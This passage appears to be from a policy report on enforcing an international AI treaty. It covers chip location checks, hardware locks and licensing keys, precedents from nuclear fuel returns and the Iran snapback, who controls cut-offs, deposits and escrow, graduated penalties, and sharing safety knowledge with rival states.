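The US Congress is considering a location requirement for exported chips in the Chip Security Act. Lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) explains that negotiators are discussing it as part of the annual defence bill and expect to publish the final text of that bill in December. The committee's version gives the government up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. Either timed signals or periodic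 inspections would meet this requirement, but Rehman points out that a smuggler who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the tracking rules "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and could show which country the chips are in.

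The Chip Security Act would not make exported chips revocable. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill in 2025, quotes a clause under which the law may not be read as requiring features that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The quoted words mean only that the law does not require such features, though CAIS Action Fund calls this a ban. *The Closing Window* (2026) goes further than the Act, proposing that new chips must prove their location in order to work. It also suggests selling fewer chips to small buyers and giving them cloud access instead.

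Location checks would not catch a treaty member that trained a forbidden model in its own declared data centre, because its chips would be where they should be. The checks would be more useful after a cut-off, if the expelled state tried to buy chips from members still allowed to have them.

### Attacks, lost keys and accidental shutdowns

A government that holds a locked chip can spend years attacking it in its own laboratories. Ansari distinguishes three kinds of attackers, which are companies that want to avoid a rule, well-funded private groups, and states with equipment that can examine and alter individual circuits. A state could probably break some chips, but breaking thousands would be slow. A laboratory that needed a day for each chip would take about 27 years to unlock 10,000.

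In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small locks over each chip to make it harder to tamper with. Each lock checks licences independently and controls some essential operation, so an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging nearby circuits. Ten thousand such locks would take up about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. Ansari doubts that this leaves enough room for protection against attackers who measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage.

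Weights are harder to protect than computing power because a state needs to extract them only once to make as many copies as it likes, while unlocking a chip gives it only that chip. As noted earlier, a copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs only about 20 chips, so the state might not need to unlock the rest of its cluster.

Ansari argues that locks do not have to be unbreakable if inspectors can tell when someone has attacked them, much as IAEA seals show whether anyone has opened a container. A damaged enclosure would then be evidence of a violation. This works for a state that wants to stay in the treaty, but an expelled state has no reason to let inspectors in.

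A stolen licensing key would be worse than a broken chip, because whoever had it could produce valid licences for every chip that trusted it. In Petrie's 2025 design, the matching public key is part of the chip's wiring, so the regulator could not replace it. A firmware lock could accept a new key through an update, but the people using the stolen key would refuse to install it. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several parties to sign each licence, which limits the damage from a theft but cannot undo it.

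Destroying the keys would have the opposite effect, permanently disabling every chip once its licences ran out. A long network failure or an attack on the licensing office could disable the chips temporarily. Petrie recommends keeping backup copies of the keys in several places and issuing licences that last for days, so there is time to deliver new ones by another route. A supplier that wants a fast cut-off would prefer licences that last only hours, but an ordinary network failure could then shut down a hospital's AI system.

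An attacker might also use the switch, and the H20 dispute showed that even a suspected switch can deter a buyer. Ansari considers the objection to remote shutdown mainly political, because shutdown would give a few chip-producing countries power over everyone else's computers, whereas the IAEA cannot switch off a member's reactor.

### Reactor fuel and the right to take it back

Nuclear suppliers have long kept some control over the dangerous goods they deliver. Russia built Iran's reactor at Bushehr and agreed in February 2005 to supply its fuel, on condition that Iran send the used fuel back. A reactor of this size produces more than 200 kilograms of plutonium a year, and returning the used fuel would remove that plutonium from Iran. Iran also has to buy new fuel regularly, because each load lasts only a few years.

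Russia had more leverage before it delivered the first load of fuel. It delayed delivery in 2007, officially because Iran was behind on its payments. Western newspapers reported that Russian officials had privately told Iran to stop enriching uranium first, but Russia denied this. Iran kept enriching, and Russia began delivering the fuel that December anyway.

The Bushehr reactor started supplying electricity in September 2011. Used fuel has to cool in water for several years before anyone can transport it safely, which ruled out early returns, but even now no shipment of the reactor's used fuel to Russia is publicly known. Iran's promise to return the fuel has given other governments some reassurance, but nobody has seen whether Iran would keep it during a serious dispute with Russia.

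American law goes further on paper. Since 1978, it has required most new nuclear cooperation agreements to let the United States demand its material and equipment back if the partner explodes a nuclear device or ends its agreement on IAEA inspections. The right also covers plutonium made with that material or equipment. The 2008 agreement with India includes such a right, but the United States would have to consult India first and pay a fair price for whatever it took back.

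The United States is not publicly known to have used such a clause to recover material from an unwilling partner. This is only weak evidence that the clauses are useless, because few partners have done anything that would trigger them, and the clauses may have helped deter some. India's 1974 nuclear test came before the law. The United States later stopped supplying fuel for the Tarapur power station near Mumbai, but the used American fuel stayed in India.

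Voluntary returns are common. Finland sent used fuel from its Soviet-built reactors at Loviisa back to the Soviet Union and then Russia until 1996, so it didn't have to store the waste. The United States and Russia have also taken back fuel from research reactors in dozens of countries. In these cases, the countries that had received the fuel were glad to give it up.

Iraq is the clearest case of a forced return, but enforcing it took a military defeat. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq began a secret crash programme to make a bomb from the highly enriched uranium that France and the Soviet Union had supplied for its research reactors. It had promised to use this fuel peacefully, and IAEA inspectors checked the fuel twice a year. The war of 1991 interrupted the work. The UN Security Council then ordered Iraq to give up the material, and the IAEA had flown the last of it to Russia by February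 1994.

A treaty could lease chips on similar terms, and inspectors could count them as they left the country. But a government expelled for secretly training a model would want to keep its chips. Without a working lock on them, the supplier would have to rely on the same kind of pressure that nuclear suppliers have. A right of return would be even less useful for weights, because a state could keep a copy.

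## Who should hold the switch, and what should trigger it?

Someone has to decide when to cut a recipient off, whether the supplier hosts the model itself or has locked it onto the recipient's chips. The earlier sections mostly dealt with suppliers cutting off members that had kept their promises. But a supplier may also let a member that has broken the treaty keep its access, because cutting it off would reduce the supplier's revenue, harm an ally or let a rival take the market. A treaty has to guard against both, and a safeguard against one can make the other more likely.

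### When a supplier would rather not enforce

Suppose a supplier makes a profit of 2 a year from selling access to a member, and inspectors find that the member has broken the treaty. The rules require a one-year suspension. The supplier loses 2 immediately and thinks there is an even chance that the member will move to a rival and never come back. With the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, losing 2 a year from the second year onwards has a present cost of 18, so a one-in-two chance of that loss has an expected cost of 9. Adding the immediate loss of 2 brings the supplier's expected cost of the suspension to 11.

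The supplier gains mainly deterrence from enforcement, because the violation has already happened. Say the treaty has ten other members, and each would be 5 percentage points more likely to cheat if this violation went unpunished. If the supplier loses 10 from every violation, enforcement is worth 10 × 0.05 × 10 = 5 to it. It would lose 11 to gain 5, so it will look for a reason not to act. The recipient can do the same calculation, and if it knows that the supplier will back down, it expects to lose nothing, rather than the 32.4 it lost from a cut-off in the earlier model.

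The other members could make enforcement cheaper for the supplier by compensating it for lost sales. But the cost of a cut-off also protects members that comply. Suppose the supplier's government could cut off an innocent member to win a trade concession worth 7, net of the damage to its reputation.

| Cost of a cut-off to the supplier | Violator (enforcement is worth 5) | Innocent member (cutting it off is worth 7) |
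|---|---|---|
| 11 | Spared | Safe |
| 6 | Spared | Cut off |
| 4 | Cut off | Cut off |

The supplier punishes the violator only if a cut-off costs less than 5, and leaves the innocent member alone only if it costs more than 7, so no single cost gives the right result in both columns. A supplier can therefore be relied on to decide for itself only if it values deterrence more than anything else it could gain by threatening a cut-off. Otherwise the treaty has to treat violators and innocent members differently, and someone other than the supplier has to judge which members are violators.

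### Four ways to make the decision

| Who decides | Danger to a compliant member | Danger that a violator escapes |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier | High if its government wants something else from the member | High if the member is an ally or a good customer |
| A vote of members | Lower, because the supplier needs support | High if the violator has friends |
| An automatic trigger after a finding by inspectors | Depends on how often inspectors are wrong | Low after a finding, but members may press inspectors not to make one |
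| A custodian or several key-holders | Low if they are independent | Depends on how many have to agree |

A supplier acting alone is fastest, since it can close an account within minutes. A vote takes longer, and the voting rule determines how easily the accused state can block a cutoff. Under consensus, it can do so alone. If nine other members vote and six have to agree, it needs four of them to withhold their support.

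The World Trade Organization got round this problem by having a ruling in a trade dispute take effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. But the organisation still appointed its appeal judges by consensus, and the United States blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, too few judges remained to hear an appeal. A losing government could then avoid a final ruling by appealing to a body that could not hear the case.

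An automatic trigger takes the decision away from the supplier and the violator's friends, but it makes inspectors' mistakes more dangerous. If inspectors checked 20 members every year and wrongly accused 1% of the innocent ones, they would make about two false findings over ten years. If there was one real violation in that time and they had an 80% chance of catching it, about 70% of their findings would be false. A second, independent team could check each finding. If it confirmed 90% of the real violations and repeated 10% of the mistakes, the false share would fall to about 20%.

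The trigger should also be something inspectors can establish, such as a government's failure to let them into a building by the agreed date. A secret training run is hard to prove, and a treaty that penalised only proven runs would give a guilty state a strong reason to refuse inspection.

A custodian is a third party that holds an asset or a key and releases or withholds it under agreed rules. Several key-holders can share this job, so that cutting off access requires a minimum number of signatures. Suppose there are five key-holders in different countries, and each has a 20% chance of taking the wrong side in any given case, out of self-interest or under pressure.

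| Signatures needed for a cut-off | Chance that a proposal to cut off an innocent member succeeds | Chance that a violator escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 67% | Under 0.1% |
| 2 of 5 | 26% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 6% | 6% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | Under 0.1% | 67% |

A single key-holder would get either case wrong 20% of the time. Requiring three of five to agree reduces both dangers by more than two thirds, provided the key-holders make their mistakes independently. If three are close allies of the supplier, the treaty in effect has one key-holder.

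The chips that Petrie and colleagues propose could enforce such a rule, because anyone from a chip's owner to a quorum of states could hold the power to set its rules. They suggest a technical device partly because it is extremely difficult to find or create a third party that every major power would trust with enforcement.

The power to stop a service is easier to share than the power to keep it running. Key-holders can refuse to renew a chip's licence, but they cannot make a supplier answer requests on its own computers. To protect a compliant member, a custodian would need a reserve of chips and current weights, as described earlier. Source-code escrow is a modest version of this for software, in which an agent holds a program's code and releases it to the customer if the developer goes bankrupt.

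### The Iran deal's snapback

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contains the best-known attempt to design a penalty that a violator's allies could not block. Iran agreed to cut its centrifuges by two thirds and its enriched uranium by 98%, and in return the UN Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions on Iran. The other parties needed a way to revoke this benefit if Iran broke the deal.

The UN Security Council normally needs nine of its 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member to impose sanctions, and Russia or China might have used its veto to protect Iran. The negotiators therefore had the Council vote on whether to continue sanctions relief. The United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) reproduces the text of the resolution, which sets out this procedure. It became known as snapback.

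1. A state that participates in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another.
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the relief. If no member has proposed one after ten days, the Council's president has to.
3. If the resolution fails, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.
4. The state that complained can stop the process during the 30 days by reporting that the problem is resolved.

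A permanent member that wants the sanctions back can veto the resolution in step 2, and no other member can then preserve the sanctions relief. In the table above, this is a cut-off that needs one signature. It protects very well against sparing a violator but hardly at all against a false accusation, because the complaining state only has to say it believes a violation occurred.

France, Germany and Britain used the procedure on 28 August 2025. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, France told the Council that Iran had been abandoning its commitments since 2019 and had exceeded every limit in the deal. The three governments had offered to extend the deadline for snapback if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and dealt with its stock of highly enriched uranium. According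 to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, they said afterwards that Iran had not engaged seriously, but Iran's foreign minister said his country had made workable proposals.

On 19 September, four members voted to continue the relief, nine voted against and two abstained. As Axios' *UN Security Council moves to impose "snapback" sanctions on Iran* (2025) points out, the American, British and French votes amounted to a veto. The resolution had too few votes to pass anyway, but the outcome still depended on holding the vote on continuing relief rather than on reimposing sanctions. Russia and China both voted for relief, so either could have vetoed an ordinary resolution to reimpose sanctions.

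A week later, the Council also rejected a delay, and Iran's foreign minister responded that the Europeans had "buried" diplomacy (United Nations, *UN / IRAN SANCTIONS VOTE*, 2025). The sanctions returned on 27 September. They include an arms embargo, limits on ballistic missiles, asset freezes, travel bans and a ban on transferring nuclear technology (Massoud, *UN Security Council votes to reimpose 'snapback' sanctions on Iran*, 2025).

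The Europeans had waited about six years after Iran began to exceed the limits. They had some hope of reviving the deal by negotiation, but the design of snapback probably contributed to the delay, because it restored either all the sanctions or none. Iran had also declared, and the resolution recorded, that it would treat the return of any sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its side of the deal. Using the penalty therefore meant giving up the agreement it was supposed to protect. The three governments acted only when their power to do so was close to its expiry date of 18 October 2025.

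### What a veto could still block

Russia told the Council that snapback had no legal, political or procedural grounds and that the three European governments were themselves "chronic violators". Britain replied that the resolution required only a notification from a participant. The wording favours Britain, but the resolution named no court or arbitrator to settle the dispute, so each side has kept to its own view.

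Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Russia said the 2015 resolution had expired in October 2025 and that Iran's nuclear programme was no longer on the Council's agenda. France answered that the sanctions had legally returned in 2025 and that the UN Secretary-General had acknowledged this. If the sanctions did return, the expiry date no longer applies, because the resolution cancels it once snapback has taken place.

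Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning, but they could obstruct enforcement. The old resolutions provided for a panel of experts to report violations, whose members the Council has to appoint by consensus. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the Council had failed to do so for a year. On 17 September 2026 eleven Council members voted to extend the panel's mandate, but Russia and China vetoed the extension. The United States said it would concentrate instead on appointing a chair for the sanctions committee. Russia and China had also opposed reviving that committee a week before the veto (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*).

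An AI treaty could have the same weakness. Even if no member can veto the trigger, someone still has to close the accounts, check that other members are not reselling access and pay the inspectors. If any of these tasks needs a new decision every year, the violator's allies can wait and block it then. The treaty would do better to appoint the people and provide the money in advance, for longer than a dispute is likely to last.

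Snapback has not brought Iran back into compliance either. Iran announced that it would suspend a recent agreement with the IAEA, and in September 2026 the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance. The sanctions were one of several influences on Iran, which had fought a 12-day war with Israel in June 2025, before anyone triggered snapback.

The most serious gap in the design appeared in 2018, when the United States left the deal even though IAEA inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within its limits. The United States reimposed its own sanctions, which hurt Iran's oil sales and banking more than the UN's, and it needed nobody's permission to do so. Snapback existed to punish Iran, and nothing in the deal penalized the United States for withdrawing a benefit from a state that was complying. China argued in 2025 that the American withdrawal had left Iran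 "no choice" but to scale back its compliance. China is not a neutral observer, but Iran did not begin to exceed the limits until 2019, the year after the withdrawal.

In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback. Most Council members replied that it was no longer a participant because it had left the deal, and the attempt failed. An AI treaty should therefore specify who may accuse a member, and whether a state that has left keeps that right.

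### Deposits from both sides

A deposit that the supplier forfeits if it cuts off an innocent member would discourage abuse. In the example above, a supplier that loses 4 from a cut-off will rightly punish the violator, but it will also cut off the innocent member for a concession worth 7, a net gain of 3. A deposit of more than 3 removes that gain without weakening enforcement, because the supplier keeps the deposit when it punishes a violator.

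*Sharing the AI Windfall* describes such an arrangement as a speculative idea. The parties would deposit something valuable, such as a large sum of money, with a neutral third party and get it back by default. A party that broke the agreement would lose its deposit, which might go to its competitor. As with the rice buyer's deposit, paying the competitor would give it a reason to make false accusations, so it might be better to put the deposit into a fund that none of the parties controls.

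Economists have worked out the theory of such deposits for climate treaties. Cutting emissions is a collective action problem much like AI safety, since every country benefits from lower emissions whether or not it cuts its own. Gerber and Wichardt (2009), in *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions*, propose that each country pay a deposit first and get it back once it has done its share. If any country refuses to pay, the others get their money back and no country has any obligation.

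To apply this to AI, suppose five states each consider giving up a dangerous project. A state that gives up its project loses 10, but each of the five, including that state, gains 3 in safety. If all five do it, each gains 15 − 10 = 5. A state that secretly keeps its project while the other four give theirs up gains 4 × 3 = 12, which is 7 more than it would gain by complying.

As with the hostage in the trust game, a deposit worth more than this removes the temptation. The general condition, from an earlier version of the theory, Gerber and Wichardt's *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions* (2007), is

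d > (a − b) × c,

where d is the deposit, c is the contribution a state promises, a is what each unit of it costs that state and b is what the state gets back from each unit. In the example c = 10, a = 1 and b = 0.3. A state cannot gain by refusing to pay the deposit either, because the agreement then collapses and it gets 0 instead of 5.

The institution that holds the money only has to resist demands for repayment, which is much easier than collecting fines from a government. Gerber and Wichardt suggest the World Bank as a possible holder. They add that the holder could require members to prove they had contributed before getting their money back. That works for emissions, which leave a record, but less well for AI, because a state can hardly prove that it has no secret training run. An AI treaty would have to accept cooperation with inspectors instead of proof.

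A state also needs enough money to cover the deposit and the contribution together, which is 17 in this case. If that is too much, the states can divide the work into yearly steps and reuse the same deposit each year.

The Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, required no deposit. A country that exceeded its limit for 2008 to 2012 was supposed to make up the excess in the next period, plus another 30%. But the country would have had to impose this penalty on itself, and it could avoid the penalty by leaving the treaty. Canada announced its withdrawal in December 2011 and paid nothing. The Norwegian political scientist Jon Hovi and several co-authors have since proposed that countries pay a deposit when they ratify and add to it every year, losing part or all of it if they miss their targets. A country that leaves could also forfeit its deposit.

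Laboratory experiments partly support the theory. In *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2013), participants decided whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit before choosing how much to contribute to a common good. They achieved almost the best possible result when the agreement required everyone to join, but the deposits worked far less well, and sometimes did harm, when it required only some of them to join. *When Does Informal Enforcement Work?* found in another experiment that penalties for breaking an agreement raised compliance only if there were also penalties for staying out. An AI treaty is unlikely to include every state, so deposits may need to be combined with other incentives to join, such as the revocable services.

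Paying a deposit does not in itself make people more trustworthy. *Does giving a deposit increase trust and trustworthiness?* (Servátka et al.) found that players sent more money to a partner who had given them a deposit, but the partner returned no more than before and ended up no better off.

Governments may also refuse to let anyone impose strong penalties on them. *The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement* argues that countries confident of complying tend to favour strong penalties, but that countries with doubts oppose them and can block them when decisions require consensus. It recommends that a smaller group of willing countries agree on the penalties first and then attract the others. In AI, the willing countries may be those with the least to give up, and the treaty would achieve little until a major AI power joined them.

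### Money, computing time or a data centre abroad

Money is the simplest deposit, and it would be most useful where hosted models are easy to replace. In the earlier model, a recipient with an outside option worth 9 loses only 8.1 when it is cut off two years after a violation. If it expects to gain 20 by cheating, that loss is 11.9 too small to deter it. A deposit that earns no interest and is lost after the same two-year delay would have to be about 14.7 to make up the difference. If inspectors catch only half of all violators, the deposit would have to be about 39.

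The United States and Iran used an escrow account in January 1981 to end a crisis in which neither trusted the other. Iran was holding 52 Americans, and the United States had frozen Iranian money. Under an agreement brokered by Algeria, the United States moved nearly $8 billion to an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. Once Algeria certified that the Americans had left Iran, the bank released the money. Another $1 billion of Iranian money went into a second account to pay American claims, and Iran had to refill that account whenever it fell below $500 million.

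This worked partly because everyone could see whether the Americans had left. A custodian under an AI treaty would have to act on inspectors' findings, which the accused government would dispute. States have also become more cautious about keeping money abroad since Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022. A deposit would have to be in a country that neither side expects to favor the other.

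A member could also pay for several years of computing time in advance and forfeit any it had not used if it broke the treaty. But the amount it could lose would shrink as it used that time. If it prepaid for three years at $1 billion a year, only $1 billion would be at stake after two years, and a government planning to cheat could wait until then. The treaty would have to require a new payment each year to bring the prepaid time back up to three years.

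A data centre pledged in a third state has an advantage over a cash deposit, because the member can use it remotely while it is pledged.

Such a hostage loses value quickly. At $30,000 each, 10,000 AI chips cost $300 million. If they lose 30% of their value every year, they are worth about $103 million after three years, so the member would have to keep adding new ones. The location also matters. A host may want the chips for itself, and a host that depends on the supplier for its defence may agree to an unfair request to switch them off. Two rivals could each hold a hostage by building data centres on each other's territory, but each would then worry about spying, and in a crisis both could lose their computers on the same day.

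A data centre abroad also gives the member a place to train a forbidden model, but inspectors should find such a centre easier to watch than one at home, since the host controls the building and the electricity supply. A treaty might therefore require members above a certain size to keep a fixed share of their chips abroad.

### From slower service to full suspension

A supplier that finds a full cut-off too expensive may still be willing to impose the small penalties that Schelling recommended. In the first example, a year's suspension cost the supplier 11 and brought deterrence worth 5. A month of reduced service might cost 0.1 in lost profit. If it also carried a 2% chance of losing the customer for good, the total cost would be about 0.5, so the supplier would do it even for a tenth of the deterrence. Iran's snapback had no such intermediate steps.

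An AI treaty could have three, with a route back from each. The losses in the table come from the earlier model, in which the service is worth 10 a year and the best substitute 6.

| Step | What could trigger it | Loss to the member | How the member gets access back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower service | A late declaration or a blocked inspection | 0.5, if service is worth a tenth less for six months | It lets the inspectors in |
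| No new models | A finding by one team of inspectors | 2 in the first year | A second team rejects the finding, or the member ends the violation |
| Full suspension | Confirmation by a second team | 4 a year | It ends the violation and passes a period of closer inspection |

The first two steps are far too small to deter a violation worth 20, but they make the third more believable and let a state that has merely been careless correct its mistake before losing much.

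Metered compute needs different treatment, because a member that lost its computing time in slow stages could finish a forbidden model before the final stage. The supplier should pause large training runs as soon as there is a credible suspicion, and resume them if inspectors find nothing. A wrongly accused member would lose a few weeks, and the treaty could compensate it with extra computing time.

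Some access should continue even during a full suspension. The Iran resolution exempted three activities from the reimposed sanctions: converting part of the Fordow enrichment plant to produce stable isotopes, exporting surplus enriched uranium, and redesigning the Arak reactor. All three made Iran's programme less dangerous. The equivalent in an AI treaty would be access that helps a state test its models for dangerous abilities, repair flaws in its software or cooperate with inspectors.

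Hospitals deserve an exemption because patients had no part in the violation. Exempting them would also make the penalty more credible, since a government that would hesitate to cut off foreign hospitals might still cut off a ministry of industry. But each exemption reduces what the violator stands to lose. If hospitals account for 30% of the member's potential loss, exempting them lowers the penalty from 32.4 to 22.7, which still deters a violation worth 20. If they account for half, the penalty falls to 16.2, which is too low to deter it.

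Governments abuse exemptions, too. While Iraq was under sanctions in the 1990s, the UN let it sell oil to buy food and medicine, and an independent inquiry later found that Saddam Hussein's government had collected about $1.8 billion in illegal payments through the programme. A weapons laboratory could just as easily use a hospital's account with a general-purpose model. The supplier could instead offer exempt users a narrow medical model and cap their use at roughly the previous year's level. For locked chips, Petrie and colleagues include "irrevocably allowed workloads" among the possible rules, which would let a hospital system keep running regardless of what happened to the rest of the agreement.

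A state that loses access must also believe that it can regain it. Under the Iran resolution, France, Germany or Britain could have stopped snapback during the 30 days by reporting that the problem was solved. No permanent member could veto the return of the sanctions, but once they had returned, lifting them again required a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. Iran therefore has little reason to expect relief in return for partial steps.

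Getting access back is worth 40 to a suspended member that would otherwise lose 4 a year indefinitely. The member will give up a secret project worth 20 only if it thinks the chance of restoration is at least 50%. The treaty can raise that chance by restoring access automatically, without a new vote, when inspectors confirm that the member has met the stated conditions. Access should not return simply because time has passed. If a suspension ends after one year, the member loses only 3.24, and a government might accept that loss in exchange for a finished model.

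## What should be handed over outright, and when?

An AI treaty may ask a state to close a research programme in return for API access. If the engineers leave and other countries move ahead, rebuilding the programme may take years, while the supplier can cut off access in an afternoon. Deposits and independent key-holders make an unfair cut-off less likely, but a government may doubt that they would restrain a great power. A transfer that the supplier cannot take back is more reassuring.

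### What a gift does to the penalty

Suppose a state has an AI programme worth 6 a year. A supplier offers it a hosted model worth 10 a year if it closes the programme. If the supplier later withdrew the model, the state, with no programme of its own, would have only a free model worth 3 a year. With the usual discount factor of 0.9, the state would accept only if it put the risk of an unfair cut-off below about 15% a year.

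The supplier could improve the offer by handing something over at the start.

| Handed over at the start | Highest yearly risk of an unfair cut-off the state would accept | Loss if the state is cut off at once for a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% | 70 |
| Technology that makes its fallback worth 5 a year instead of 3 | 44% | 50 |
| Money or goods worth 20 | 67% | 70 |

Gifts of technology and money both make the state much more willing to join, but technology also weakens the penalty of losing the service because it partly replaces that service. Money leaves the penalty unchanged unless the state spends it on its own model. A supplier that wants to reassure a recipient should therefore first look for gifts that are valuable for reasons other than replacing the service, such as cash, medical treatments or power lines. Dennis and colleagues recommend that donors immediately start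 low-risk forms of sharing, such as basic digital infrastructure and AI applications for development goals.

The supplier takes a risk, because a state that always meant to cheat could sign, collect its 20 and start a secret training run.

### Sharing power as well as benefits

A state that gives up a chance to lead in AI may want a share of power as well as money. *Sharing the AI Windfall* gives three examples of power-sharing: sharing model weights, sharing offensive military technology, and granting a veto over important decisions about developing and using frontier AI. The line between power-sharing and benefit-sharing is blurry because a large enough irrevocable payment also makes the recipient more powerful.

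Power-sharing can be revocable, because a supplier can grant a veto and later ignore it. It cannot recover model weights once it has sent them, so a state that fears betrayal will prefer the weights to a veto, even if the veto would give it more influence while the agreement lasted.

The supplier could instead offer technology that mainly helps with defence. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests giving rivals narrow AI models for defence in return for credible promises to stop certain dangerous projects and not to steal American model weights. Better protection against cyberattacks or engineered diseases would give a rival less reason to race. But defensive technology can also be destabilising, because a country with excellent missile defences may be less afraid to attack.

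If states expect a generous reward for slowing down, they also have a reason to speed up first so that they have more to offer in exchange.

### When shared knowledge calms a race

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) give a different reason to transfer knowledge: it keeps the recipient strong enough to hold the supplier to its promise. Their model has two states, a leader and a laggard, that can both do AI research. Research costs money, sometimes produces a discovery, and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. Any discovery may be "transformative AI", which ends the race and gives the winner a lasting advantage.

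The leader and the laggard can avoid racing by making a deal. The laggard stops its research, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

The deal holds only if the laggard is neither too close to the leader nor too far behind, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. In one of their numerical examples, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. If it is three or more behind, the leader prefers to stop sharing because it has little to fear. Both keep the deal only when the gap is two. In the same example, if defeat is made less harmful, the deal fails at every gap because the leader no longer minds a race enough to keep sharing to avoid one.

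When ordinary discoveries bring little benefit, a laggard that is far behind gives up even if it gets nothing. When accidents are very harmful, the leader may keep sharing with a distant laggard just to stop it from experimenting.

Regular payments of money can fail to sustain a deal that sharing knowledge would sustain. The leader pulls further ahead while it pays, until the laggard can no longer compete and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it would start racing shortly before that point. The leader can foresee that too and would stop paying even earlier, and by the same reasoning the deal collapses at the start. A single large payment does no better, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Stafford and Trager mention API access in a footnote as another way to compensate a laggard without sharing knowledge. It would presumably have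 the same weakness as regular payments.

A state that has received only API access for ten years may be unable to resume its own research, and its supplier will know that. For a recipient, this is probably the best argument against relying only on hosted services.

The argument depends on strong assumptions. The model has only two states, and in its basic version each can see what the other is doing. Stafford and Trager relax the assumption of visibility and find that a deal can sometimes survive even if the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research. This works best when transformative AI is far off or accidents are likely, because the laggard then has little to gain by cheating. The model also measures knowledge in equal units, so a negotiator cannot use it to judge whether a six-month lag is too small, too large or about right.

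Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The first American and Soviet drafts offered other states very little. Several countries that could have built a bomb within a decade objected, and the final text promised them help with peaceful nuclear technology. But Stafford and Trager also cite studies that found states were more likely to seek weapons if they had received civilian nuclear help. India, for example, had used a Canadian reactor to pursue weapons.

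### Locks for a rival's bombs

A supplier may want even a hostile state to have some technologies. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without authorisation. It told the Soviet Union about the locks, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. In December 1962 a senior Pentagon lawyer, John McNaughton, described the American approach in a public speech.

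The United States did not make the information conditional on good behaviour. Doing so would have made no sense, because taking the locks away from a badly behaved Soviet Union would have made Soviet weapons less safe.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied this case and later ones in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He argues that a country may want to help a rival and still struggle to do so, because the technology can be hard to share. A general description may be enough for a simple lock, but a complicated safety system requires detailed conversations between specialists. They have to explain enough to be useful without revealing how their own weapons work, which is easier if they already know and trust one another.

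RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a similar lesson. Earlier contacts helped the Americans and Soviets cooperate, while a lack of them made it harder to share the locks with China and Pakistan, despite good reasons to do so. American officials also feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness if it had better control over them. Pakistani officials reportedly feared that an American lock might contain a hidden switch.

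Contacts between experts take a long time to build and can lapse quickly. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) reports that American and Chinese scientists began working together on nuclear science, power and civil safety soon after the political opening of the early 1970s. In 2016 the two governments opened a nuclear security centre near Beijing. Official engagement on nuclear security has since broken down. NTI (2026), an American non-profit, reports that it helped bring experts from both countries to the centre in July to continue the discussions. A treaty that suspended all scientific contact as a penalty could destroy relationships that both sides would need in an emergency.

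### Safety knowledge that also helps a developer

AI safety methods are harder to separate from other technology than a lock is from a bomb. RAND gives three examples. Developers use human ratings to train models to behave well, but a government can use the same method to make a model repeat state ideology. A test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks can also be used to train a model to carry them out. Research into how models work internally is meant to make them easier to check, but it has also given developers ideas for more efficient designs.

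RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of these methods anyway, but argues that even a few months' lead could matter if progress becomes much faster. It considers non-technical cooperation safer and thinks the United States could learn from it too. For instance, in early 2025 all three of China's regulations on AI systems already required some form of incident reporting.

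A supplier could sort its safety help by how much it would also help a developer.

| Type of help | Why the supplier would want a violator to have it | What else the violator could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and emergency contacts | It may avoid repeating someone else's accident | Very little |
| Repairs for common software | Criminals find it harder to steal its models | Study a repair to find the original flaw and attack anyone who has not installed it |
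| Tests for dangerous abilities | It can find a danger before releasing a model | Train a model to pass or exploit the tests |
| Methods for making models follow instructions | Its models are less likely to act in ways nobody intended | Make more useful models, including military ones |

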